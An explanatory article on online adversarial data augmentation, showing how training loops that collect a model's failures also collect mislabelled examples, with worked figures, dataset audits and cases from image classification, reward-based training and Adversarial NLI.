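# Online adversarial data augmentation: training on generated hard examples and the risk of wrong labels

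## How a training loop gathers hard examples, and why wrong labels gather with them

Online adversarial data augmentation trains a machine-learning model on examples chosen because the model fails on them. During training, a person, an algorithm or another model (the generator) produces new inputs and looks for ones that the model being trained (the target model) gets wrong. Those inputs join the training data along with the answers recorded as correct. The target model trains again, its mistakes change, and the generator looks for new ones. Developers apply the method to image classifiers, safety filters, search engines and language models that solve mathematics problems. The method's weak point is that sometimes the model is right and the recorded answer is wrong, and a search for failures picks up these cases along with the real failures.

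*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One film review praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and a sentiment classifier correctly called it positive. TextFooler changed the phrase to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched to negative. This counted as a successful attack because the new text kept the original label, "positive". Few readers would call the new review positive, so the label no longer fit and the classifier's answer was reasonable.

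Such cases were common. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of a passage. The average was 3.28, below the threshold of 4 that they had set. When they added a grammar checker and tighter limits on similarity, the program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, though some of the lost successes were fair edits that the tighter limits also blocked. Training on the original program's examples lowered the classifier's accuracy, but training on the stricter version's examples did not. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, had people judge the output of three attack programs and concluded that such programs in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the sentence. In the simplest case, given in *HotFlip* (2017), changing "good" to "bad" in a review should change the model's answer.

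### The loop, step by step

A classifier normally learns from labelled data, which pairs each input with a label, the answer that counts as correct. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs move closer to the labels. It has no other information about the correct answers, so it fits the model to a wrong label just as it does to a right one.

Data augmentation enlarges a labelled dataset by altering the inputs in ways that should not change their labels. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is flipped, cropped or darkened. Ordinary augmentation makes such changes at random, while adversarial augmentation searches for altered or wholly new inputs that the target model currently gets wrong. "Online" means that the search runs during training, against the latest version of the model, so each round targets the weaknesses that remain after the previous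 one.

The aim is to collect hard examples, which are correctly labelled inputs that the target model gets wrong or rarely gets right. A mislabelled example is stored with a wrong label, so a correct response to it counts as a failure. Label noise is the presence of such examples, measured as their share of the data. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for benchmarking methods that assess labels, distinguishes several problems that label noise poses, including finding the mislabelled examples, estimating how many there are, and training well despite them.

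In active learning, a close relative of adversarial augmentation, an algorithm picks unlabelled inputs, often those the model is least certain about, and a person labels them. The label comes after the choice, so a wrong label cannot be the reason for choosing an example, though people may mislabel confusing inputs more often than plain ones. In adversarial augmentation, the label usually exists first, and the loop selects examples where the model's prediction differs from it. In the hybrid method of *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023), which falls between these two, the model labels some of the inputs itself. Filtering those labels sharply reduced the number of wrong ones but did not always raise accuracy.

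In outline, the adversarial loop runs as follows.

```
start with: target model M, checker C,
            empty verified pool V, empty unverified pool U

for each round:
    generate   candidates (input x, label y) aimed at M's failures
    check      each pair with C:
                   accepted   -> V
                   undecided  -> U
                   rejected   -> discard
    score      the pairs in V by how often M misses y
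    sample     a batch from V, favouring high scores,
               and mix it with ordinary training data
    retrain    M on the batch
    refresh    the scores in V, using the retrained M
```

The checker decides whether an example and its label are valid. It can be a second person, a program that runs code, a proof checker, or another model. Pairs it accepts go into the verified pool, and pairs it has not yet checked or cannot decide on go into the unverified pool. The verified pool often works as a priority queue, in which a score determines what the model trains on next. Systems differ widely in how they compute this score.

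A training loop has to check each generated problem before scoring its difficulty. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, explain that without this check, a generator that is itself being trained learns to write invalid problems, because it earns a reward whenever the target model fails and the target model always fails on an invalid problem. They call the result "spurious difficulty". In their loop, the checker first accepts or rejects each problem together with its reference answer. The target model then attempts each accepted problem ten times, and the success rate is the share of attempts that match the reference answer. Accepted problems stay in an archive, and the current model attempts them again in each iteration. Those with a success rate between 10% and 90% become eligible for training. The scores are updated because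 a problem that defeated the model a round ago may now be easy, and an old score would still give it high priority for training.

The cautious way to handle the unverified pool is to hold its examples back until a better check is possible. This reduces coverage, mostly of hard examples, because checkers struggle with those too. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and mathematics questions, illustrates the problem. Its developers found wrong answer keys in their data and had a large language model attempt every question, accepting a question as soon as any attempt matched the key. About 80% of the questions were accepted after a single attempt and another 8% in a second stage; the rest went on to sixteen attempts each. Questions that still have no match include some with wrong keys and some that are too hard for the model, and this procedure cannot tell them apart.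 A match also doesn't prove that the key is right, since a model with sixteen tries may match a wrong key by luck or by making the same mistake as whoever wrote it.

Alternatively, the developer can give unverified examples less weight in training, or send them to a person to label, which amounts to active learning. The developer can also use the input and ignore the label, for instance by training the model to give the same answer to an input and a slightly altered copy of it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes two harsher treatments for examples where a model confidently predicts a different label: delete them, or replace the label with the model's prediction. Replacing labels keeps the dataset at full size, but in an adversarial loop it would mislabel the hard examples, because those are correctly labelled inputs that the model gets wrong.

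### Why a better model brings in a dirtier harvest

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 examples for a task with two possible answers, 970 with correct labels and 30 (3%) with wrong ones. The target model gives the true answer 95% of the time, and the loop keeps every example on which the model's answer differs from the label.

The model errs on 5% of the 970 correctly labelled examples, which yields 48.5 hard examples on average. It gives the true answer on 95% of the 30 mislabelled ones, and with only two possible answers, the true answer always contradicts the wrong label. The loop counts these answers as failures too, which adds another 28.5 examples. Of the 77 examples it collects, 37% have a wrong label, compared with 3% of the candidates.

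If the model improves to 99% accuracy, it fails on 9.7 of the correctly labelled examples and is wrongly marked as failing on 29.7 of the mislabelled ones, so about 75% of the collected examples have wrong labels. Adding a checker that passes 90% of good labels and 10% of bad ones lowers that share to about 25%, and lowers the share before the improvement to about 6%.

| Accuracy of the target model | Correctly labelled failures | Mislabelled "failures" | Share wrong without a checker | Share wrong after the checker |
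|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97 | 27 | 22% | 3% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% | 6% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 30.0 | 97% | 77% |

The number of mislabelled examples hardly moves from row to row. The hard examples are what runs out. In terms of odds, with *e* for the share of wrong labels among the candidates and *a* for the model's accuracy:

odds that a harvested label is wrong = *e*/(1 − *e*) × *a*/(1 − *a*)

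Once the model's error rate has fallen to the error rate of the labels, which happens here at 97% accuracy, half of the gathered examples have wrong labels. A checker multiplies the odds that a gathered example's label is wrong by the rate at which it passes wrong labels divided by the rate at which it passes correct ones, which is one ninth here. This exactly cancels the effect of selection for a model with 90% accuracy but falls far short for one with 99.9% accuracy, so a checker that was good enough at the start of training may not be good enough at the end.

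Repeating the loop makes the problem worse. Suppose the 95% model trains on the examples it gathered, learns half of the 48.5 hard ones, and keeps giving the true answer on the 28.5 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels among the examples it still "fails" then rises from 37% to 54%. If it learns the wrong labels instead, those examples no longer count as failures, but only because the model now reproduces the wrong labels.

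With real data, the share of wrong labels among the gathered examples may be higher or lower than these figures. It depends on the model's accuracy on the generated candidates, which falls when the generator is good at finding true weaknesses. At 50% accuracy, wrong labels would be no more common among the gathered examples than among the candidates. However, a generator that alters its inputs heavily will produce more than 3% wrong labels. The figures also rest on the assumptions that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and that the model is as accurate on mislabelled examples as on the rest.

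Measurements on images show that the last assumption is the weakest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that people have relabelled twice since its release. The paper studies how researchers build difficult test sets, not training data, but the selection step is the same in both cases, which is to keep what the models get wrong. By one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is 28% among the images that a standard classifier (a ResNet-50) gets wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison get the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those that the relabelling could decide have a wrong label. Only 11% of them are what a hardness filter is meant to find, a correctly labelled picture of a single object for which no model names anything actually present.

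Guo writes the relation as θ = π*c*/*f*, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* is the share of all images that the filter keeps, *c* is the share of mislabelled images that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the kept images. In the two-class example, *c* is 0.95. For single ImageNet classifiers, the median *c* was 0.53, so a typical classifier repeated the wrong label on nearly half of the mislabelled images, perhaps because the wrong class looked much like the right one. If *c* is 0.5 in the two-class example, the shares of wrong labels fall from 37% to 24% and from 75% to 61%, which are still large.

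The prediction about better models holds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes where 0.8% of the test labels conflict with the most common human answer. The best classifier that Guo tested there also missed 0.8% of the images. The strictest filters built from the stronger of Guo's two groups of classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those were mislabelled. Filters built from the weaker group kept proportionally fewer mislabelled images. When Guo compared classifiers of matched accuracy from the two groups, their filters let through similar shares of wrong labels, which suggests that accuracy caused the difference.

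Wrong labels also gather among hard examples in generated text. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked people to change individual words in 170 film reviews to fool a classifier while keeping the sentiment, and then had other people judge the results. The edits kept the sentiment in 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier and 90% of those that did not. The figures for an automated attack called BAE were 82% and 97%. Selection probably accounts for only part of the gap among the human edits. Someone who keeps changing words until the classifier makes a mistake is also likely to keep changing the meaning, so searching for failures can create wrong labels as well as collect them.

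Researchers who clean datasets have long used the same signal, confident disagreement between model and label, to find bad labels. *LiLAW* (2025), a method for weighting training examples, displays the 25 images with the highest disagreement score in a noisy image set, and all 25 are mislabelled. Guo found that keeping the images on which all 66 classifiers fail selects wrong labels about as well as ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label (61% against 58%). A loop that trains on its most persistent failures is therefore in effect training on the examples that a label-error detector would flag. Cleaning by the same signal discards hard examples along with wrong labels, and *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) observes that existing methods struggle to tell correct labels from incorrect ones among the examples a model fits worst. Because disagreement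 alone can't distinguish a hard example from a wrong label, the loop needs a checker with some other source of information.

A separate human check can limit wrong labels among hard examples. ImageNet-A is a test set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, from which people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's audit, one annotator who could not see the models' answers found 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The filter also restricted the model to 200 classes, so the human selection may not fully explain this result. Examples can also remain hard after checking. From the ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, Guo kept the 444 on which both relabellings found only the labelled class. Models not used in the filtering scored 22% on the unchecked images and 44% on the checked ones.

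### Rewards in place of labels

Language models that solve problems mostly learn from generated problems in another way, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how the model writes several candidate solutions to a question and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The update then makes rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, so the model needs no worked solutions to imitate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checkers, which include symbolic algebra programs, unit tests for code and proof checkers. The only failure it names is a wrong solution passing the check. It omits the case in which the checker compares solutions with a wrong stored answer, which happened with the keys in *Aryabhata 2* and is a particular risk with generated problems.

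A common form of the update, group-relative scoring, judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

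This changes the effect of a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong and all eight of the model's attempts give the true answer, none match the key, so the advantages are all zero and the only harm is wasted computation. But if one attempt gives the wrong answer stored in the key, it receives +2.65 and the seven correct attempts receive −0.38 each, so the update strengthens the mistake. A wrong key therefore does damage when some of the model's attempts match it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, similarly notes that a wrong label need not produce a wrong reward, because incorrect attempts rarely match an incorrect key.

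Harmful agreement is likely when the same model writes the problems and the answer keys. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted a misreading in a small language model, so that it took "at most *n*" to mean "fewer than *n*". The model wrote programming tasks, and the loop ran the model's own programs to obtain the keys. The model then attempted each task eight times and trained on the solutions that matched the key, provided that between one and seven did. (This is plain fine-tuning, but the filter drops tasks where all or none of the attempts match, which group-relative scoring also ignores.) Running the programs guaranteed that each key was a program's true output, but not that the program was correct. In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the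 model read the phrase correctly in at most 3% of its test answers, compared with between 23% and 58% when the keys came from a copy of the model without the misreading.

Even with correct keys, training did not always fix the model's errors. Chauhan and colleagues also gave the model a habit of counting list positions from zero, which it then followed on nearly every attempt. Almost none of its answers matched a correct key, so the filter dropped almost all of the tasks that could have corrected the habit, and in one run of six rounds the habit barely changed. A problem with no matches in eight attempts may have a wrong key, or it may expose a misconception that training should remove, and the success rate is the same in both cases.

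## Image classifiers: altered inputs that keep their old labels

In adversarial training of image classifiers, the generator alters a labelled photograph, and the altered version keeps the original's label. Usually no person or program checks it before the target model trains on it. The generator makes new versions at every training step and the loop then discards them, so there is no verified pool or priority queue. The only safeguard is a limit on how far the generator may change the picture. Developers set this limit believing that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

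Unlike the loops described so far, which pick out images the model gets wrong, this one alters images whether or not the model fails on them, and chooses among the possible versions of each. Labels that were wrong from the start therefore do not pile up. The danger is that the version it chooses for a correctly labelled image no longer fits the label.

### The search inside each training step

Adversarial training has two nested parts, a search for the worst change to each image and an adjustment of the classifier to withstand it:

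min over *θ* of the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its stored label, and *f* the classifier with parameters *θ*. The loss *L* is high when the classifier gives *y* a low probability. The perturbation *δ* is the change to the pixels, and *ε* limits its size, usually by capping the change to each pixel. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the classifier to predict *y* for the altered image.

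Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, write one step as

*x*(*t*+1) = Π( *x*(*t*) + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*(*t*)), *y*)) )

The gradient ∇*L* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by *α* in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π limits the total change to *ε* from the pixel's original value. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with *α* = 2 and *ε* = 8. If brightening keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. After perhaps ten steps, the classifier trains on the resulting image with the label *y*.

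The label appears in both parts, since the search uses *y* to determine which answer to move away from. This caused a problem in early work. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on ImageNet using a single step of size *ε*. The classifier got 76.6% of unaltered test images right, but 88.7% of images altered by the same attack with *ε* = 8, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a single step computed from the true label is so predictable that the network had learned to recognise the change and infer the label from it, which they called label leaking. When they instead trained and tested with a step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which does not use the label, accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones.

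Label leaking can happen even when every label is correct, so it is separate from label noise. It makes hard examples easy and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A leaking generator would also help the model reproduce wrong stored labels as readily as right ones. Leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used several smaller steps, which alter images in more varied ways. Even the version of single-step training without leaking got only 3.0% of images right against a multi-step attack at *ε* = 8. The later experiments described below mostly use PGD.

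### Generators that learn which alterations are hard

Adversarial augmentation can also use rotations, crops and colour changes instead of pixel noise, with a second network learning which of them the target model handles worst. *Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in a photograph. The generator reads the target model's internal features for an image and outputs probabilities over, for example, seven ranges of scaling and nine of rotation, from which the system samples an alteration. When the generator chose a rotation directly, training collapsed because the generator tended to turn people upside down, which was usually the hardest case.

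To train the generator, the system alters each image twice, once as the generator proposes and once at random, and compares the target model's losses. If the generator's version is harder, the probability *P*ᵢ of the range it sampled goes up at the expense of the others:

new *P*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ + *αP*ᵢ, and for every other range, new *P*ⱼ = *P*ⱼ − *αP*ᵢ/(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of ranges, and *α* now sets the size of the reward. If the generator's version is easier, a penalty lowers *P*ᵢ by *βP*ᵢ and splits that amount equally among the other ranges. Suppose one of nine rotation ranges has a probability of 0.20, and *α* and *β* are both 0.5. A reward raises that probability to 0.30 and lowers each of the other eight by 0.0125. A penalty lowers it to 0.10 and raises the others by 0.0125 each. The adjusted probabilities then become the generator's training target.

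On a validation set from the MPII pose dataset, the method raised accuracy from 87.0% with random alterations to 87.8%. On the Leeds Sports Pose test set, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The labels were fairly likely to stay correct even without a checker, because each label is a set of joint coordinates, and a program that rotates the image can rotate the coordinates with it. The generator could also hide parts of the image's features, but this did not move the joints. Comparing two versions of one image should also help, since a misplaced joint in the original annotation raises the loss on both versions and so adds little to the generator's reward.

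*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to image classification. Its policy network builds policies from pairs of operations, chosen from a list of 16 that includes rotation, colour inversion and blanking out a patch, each at one of ten strengths. The system applies several policies to the same batch of images, and the target model trains on all the altered versions. The policy network's reward for each policy is the target model's loss under that policy, relative to its loss under the others. Training this way raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.3% to 79.4%.

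The labels in this system stay correct only if people choose suitable operations. Flipping suits most photographs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not suit MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also kept the strength of the operations moderate, though their stated reason was to make training converge.

*Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2021) later cast doubt on whether the adversarial part had produced the gain. Blaas and colleagues replaced the policy network with an exhaustive search for the hardest alteration after each pass through the data. Test accuracy fell below that of a simple baseline, and random alterations did better. The exhaustive search chose one of the two highest strengths 77% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the policy network, which had sampled its operations almost evenly. Blaas and colleagues therefore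 credit the original success to randomness and a mild increase in difficulty during training. They suspect that the hardest alterations moved the images too far from real ones. They did not test whether people could still name what the images showed, so wrong labels may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

A more recent system builds a limit into the generator's reward. In *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024), a policy network chooses alterations for each image before the pixel attack begins. Its main reward is

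(loss after the attack − loss before it) − *λ* × (rise in a reference model's loss)

The reference model is trained only on unaltered images. The penalty grows when an alteration makes this model assign a much lower probability to the stored label, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. A further term keeps the choices varied. The penalty is the closest these systems come to checking labels, but it is a weak check because the reference model's loss rises both when an image becomes harder to classify and when it no longer matches its label. Li and colleagues tune *λ* for accuracy and robustness, and the penalty never rejects an image outright.

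### What people see in the altered image

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether a change within the usual limits can alter what a picture shows. They used MNIST images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers had trained MNIST classifiers to withstand changes of 0.3 or 0.4 to every pixel. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original's pixels to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with unaltered ones.

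At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images when changes were limited to 0.3, and for 37 when the limit was 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of those changed class. People gave identical answers on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The classifiers that best withstood ordinary attacks did worst on these images. Among the images that people now read as a different digit at a limit of 0.3, a classifier with no adversarial training matched people's labels on 33%, and one trained with PGD at that limit matched them on none. Another classifier had a correct mathematical proof that its accuracy, measured against the original labels, would stay at 87% or more under any change up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's images at that limit, but it matched people's labels on only 63% of them, and on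 12% of the handmade ones, because many of the original labels no longer fitted.

These rates don't estimate label noise in adversarial training, because Tramèr and colleagues searched for images that change class for people, while PGD searches for images that the target model gets wrong. But the min-max objective requires the old label everywhere within the limit, including at the points that Tramèr and colleagues found. The two searches also become more alike as the model improves. A model that classified every image as people do would depart from the old label only where the image had changed class or become ambiguous, so PGD could find only such images to train on.

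The limits on MNIST are also unusually wide, at 30% or 40% of the brightness range. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3%. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers could train strongly robust classifiers, though they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that the attacks in a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark also produce some invalid images. Its preliminary results indicate that attacks during training do too, but the study had only three participants.

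A better measure of distance between images would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because such a measure could be used to label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A limit on distance is therefore a quick but imperfect check that an altered image keeps its label, and making it reliable would require solving the classification task the model is being trained to do.

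### Labels that are too certain

An image can also become ambiguous without changing class. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this happens throughout adversarial training. They treat an image's true label as a set of probabilities, which can be thought of as the share of people who would choose each class. Suppose an attack makes a clear picture of a cat slightly ambiguous, so that the true probabilities are 90% cat and 10% other animals, but the stored label is still "cat" with full certainty. Over many such pictures, Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise, because labels drawn from the true probabilities would differ from the stored ones a tenth of the time.

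This notion is broader than mislabelling because it also covers labels that are too certain. "Cat" is still the best single answer for every one of those pictures, and a person checking them might accept them all.

From the mismatch, Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the noise. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is now a small chance of error, the share of noisy labels in the altered training set is at least

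(*ε*/2)(1 − *q*)(*σ*ₘ/*L*) − (*ε*²/4)*σ*_M − √(log(2/*δ*)/2*N*)

Here *q* is the average true probability of the stored labels on the unaltered images, which is close to 1 for clear pictures, and *N* is the number of images. *L* now limits how fast the true probability can change between nearby images, and *σ*ₘ and *σ*_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability. When *ε* is small, the first term dominates, so the guaranteed minimum noise grows with the size of the perturbation and the ambiguity of the original images. If every original is perfectly clear, the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. The constants are unknown for real photographs, so the formula shows what the noise depends on but cannot be used to calculate its amount.

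Dong and colleagues use these noisy labels to explain robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy often levels off, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy on images that an attacker has altered) typically peaks on test images and then falls while the model keeps improving on its training images. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy fell from 47.35% at its best to 41.42% at the end. Over the same period, accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 82.67% to 84.91%, so stopping early would have meant lower accuracy on those images. They argue that noisy labels increase the model's variance, meaning how much its predictions depend on the particular training set, and that this makes overfitting much more pronounced than in ordinary training.

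If so, a fixed set of altered images should cause the same decline. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained classifier, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With a perturbation of 16/255, test error fell and then clearly rose. It did not rise with unperturbed images or with random noise, even at 80/255, a level they chose to give a similar test error.

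The altered images stayed the same throughout training, so the decline can occur without changing images. The random-noise comparison also shows that degrading images is not enough to cause it. The experiment does not establish that the labels were the reason, because attacked images differ from randomly degraded ones in other ways, and the perturbation limit of 16/255 is twice the usual one. As supporting evidence, Dong and colleagues report that the decline disappears when the perturbation is small or the original images are clear, as the bound would suggest. They also found that in a large network, robust error starts falling again after about 1,000 passes through the data. Researchers had previously seen this second fall in ordinary training, often when many of the labels were wrong.

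The proposed remedy is to give each altered image a less certain label. A first classifier goes through adversarial training and predicts probabilities for the altered image. The developer adjusts how confident these are and mixes them with the stored label:

new label = *λ* × (adjusted prediction) + (1 − *λ*) × (stored label)

The adjustment and the weight *λ* are both chosen using a validation set, which gave a *λ* of 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The drop in robust accuracy late in training shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the best robust accuracy rose to 49.05%. With an earlier version that used fixed settings, the drop was 2.43 points. The result fits the label-noise account, but softer labels also discourage memorisation in general, so they could help even if the stored labels were right. The corrected labels come from another model with the same design, and when both models misclassify an image,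 the new label will contain the mistake.

### Wrong labels that were there from the start

Zhu and colleagues report the seemingly opposite result that adversarial training protects a model from wrong labels. They changed 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random. By the end of ordinary training, the network reproduced the wrong labels as accurately as the right ones, and its test accuracy had dropped. With adversarial training, it reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels, and test accuracy declined little or not at all.

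They attribute this to smoothing. An image with a randomly wrong label usually sits among correctly labelled images of the same kind. Adversarial training makes the network predict the same label throughout the area around each image. Because most of the mislabelled image's neighbours are correctly labelled, the network has difficulty predicting a different label in a small region among them. As a result, a mislabelled image tends to lie close to a decision boundary, and PGD needs only a step or two to change the network's prediction from the stored label to another. Zhu and colleagues used the number of steps to find wrong labels, and it separated them from right ones better than the loss did. Their system replaces an image's label with the network's own prediction when the number of steps is low and the loss is high.

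Correctly labelled but unusual images also needed few steps; a deer against a confusing background needed two. The step count has the same weakness as the disagreement signals Guo examined, since it flags hard examples along with wrong labels.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different noise and different measurements. Zhu and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random, so correctly labelled neighbours could outweigh them. According to Dong and colleagues, the attack itself creates label noise across the whole training set, so the neighbours' labels are affected too. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on unaltered test images. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, that accuracy rose even as robust accuracy fell. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the effect of scattered human labelling errors while adding doubtful labels of its own.

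### The hardest images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace robust overfitting to the hardest training images. They ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often a model had misclassified them during training. In adversarial training, robust test accuracy began to fall just as the model began to classify the hardest 10,000 correctly.

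To test whether the model was memorising those images, they trained one model on the full set and another without the hardest 5,000. Under attack, the first got up to 100% of these images right and the second got none. A model that had never trained on the easiest 5,000 still got many of them right. Some of this contrast follows from the ranking, since the images ranked hardest are ones that models tend to get wrong. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on the ordinary test set, after training models on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images.

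| Training images | Ordinary training, unaltered test images | Adversarial training, unaltered test images | Adversarial training, attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest, so most of their labels must have been right. In adversarial training, the hardest images left the model with an accuracy below 10%, which is worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues explain that these images contain only features that an attack can erase, so the model can only memorize each image. Dong and colleagues' account would be that the images were already ambiguous and the attack made their labels doubtful. Asking people to label the attacked images would help to decide between these explanations.

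Correct labels on the hardest images did little for robustness. When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels, robust accuracy stayed about the same, though accuracy on unaltered images fell. Random labels on the easiest 5,000 lowered both. Removing the hardest 10,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing more began to undo the gain in robust accuracy.

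Their alternative keeps every image and softens its label by shifting weight to the other classes in proportion to the image's difficulty. The easiest image's label stays fully certain. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Spreading the same total softening evenly across all images gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the method raised robust accuracy from 35.20% to 42.01%. It does not try to identify wrong labels, so it softens correct and wrong labels equally when their images are equally hard.

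## Adversarial NLI: people write the hard examples and other people check them

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) relies on people to keep labels correct. One person writes each example to fool the model, and others check the label before the example counts as a model failure. Developers of image classifiers instead trust a limit on pixel changes to keep labels correct, but a similar limit doesn't work for text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

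In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a short passage (the context) and a sentence about it (the hypothesis). It predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the context (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one example, the context describes a journalist's career before his assassination, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. The person who wrote the hypothesis suspected that the model had not learned the phrase.

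### One round of collection

1. A paid online worker receives a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The current model classifies the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model chooses another label, the worker explains why it may have gone wrong.
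4. Two other people (the verifiers) label the pair. If they disagree, a third person settles the matter.
5. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and on existing NLI data, and the next round begins against the new model.

Examples from every round stay in the training data, with no priority queue. Where an example may go depends on how it fared:

| Outcome | Did people check it? | Use |
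|---|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | No | Training only |
| The model chose another label, and two verifiers sided with the writer | Yes | Training, development or test |
| The model chose another label, and two verifiers agreed on a label other than the writer's | Yes, and they replaced the label | Training only |
| The model chose another label, and the verifiers reached no agreement | Yes | Discarded |

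More than four fifths of the training set consists of examples that the model got right and nobody checked. The risk of wrong labels is smaller than it sounds, because a good model will usually disagree with a wrong label, and the example then goes to the verifiers. A wrong label goes unchecked only if the model makes the same mistake as the writer.

Wrong labels do more harm in a test set, where they mark correct answers as errors. Nie and colleagues drew the test sets, and the development sets used to compare models, only from model failures where two verifiers had confirmed the writer's label. They also balanced the labels in the test sets. To see whether models were merely learning the writers' habits, they included test examples by writers whose work never appeared in the training data.

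### How often the failures were real

In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT, an early language model trained on two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Later rounds used groups of models based on its stronger successor, RoBERTa, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Training / development / test examples | Model differed from the writer's label | Verifiers confirmed the failure | Share of apparent failures confirmed |
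|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |
| All | 162,865 / 3,200 / 3,200 | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% |

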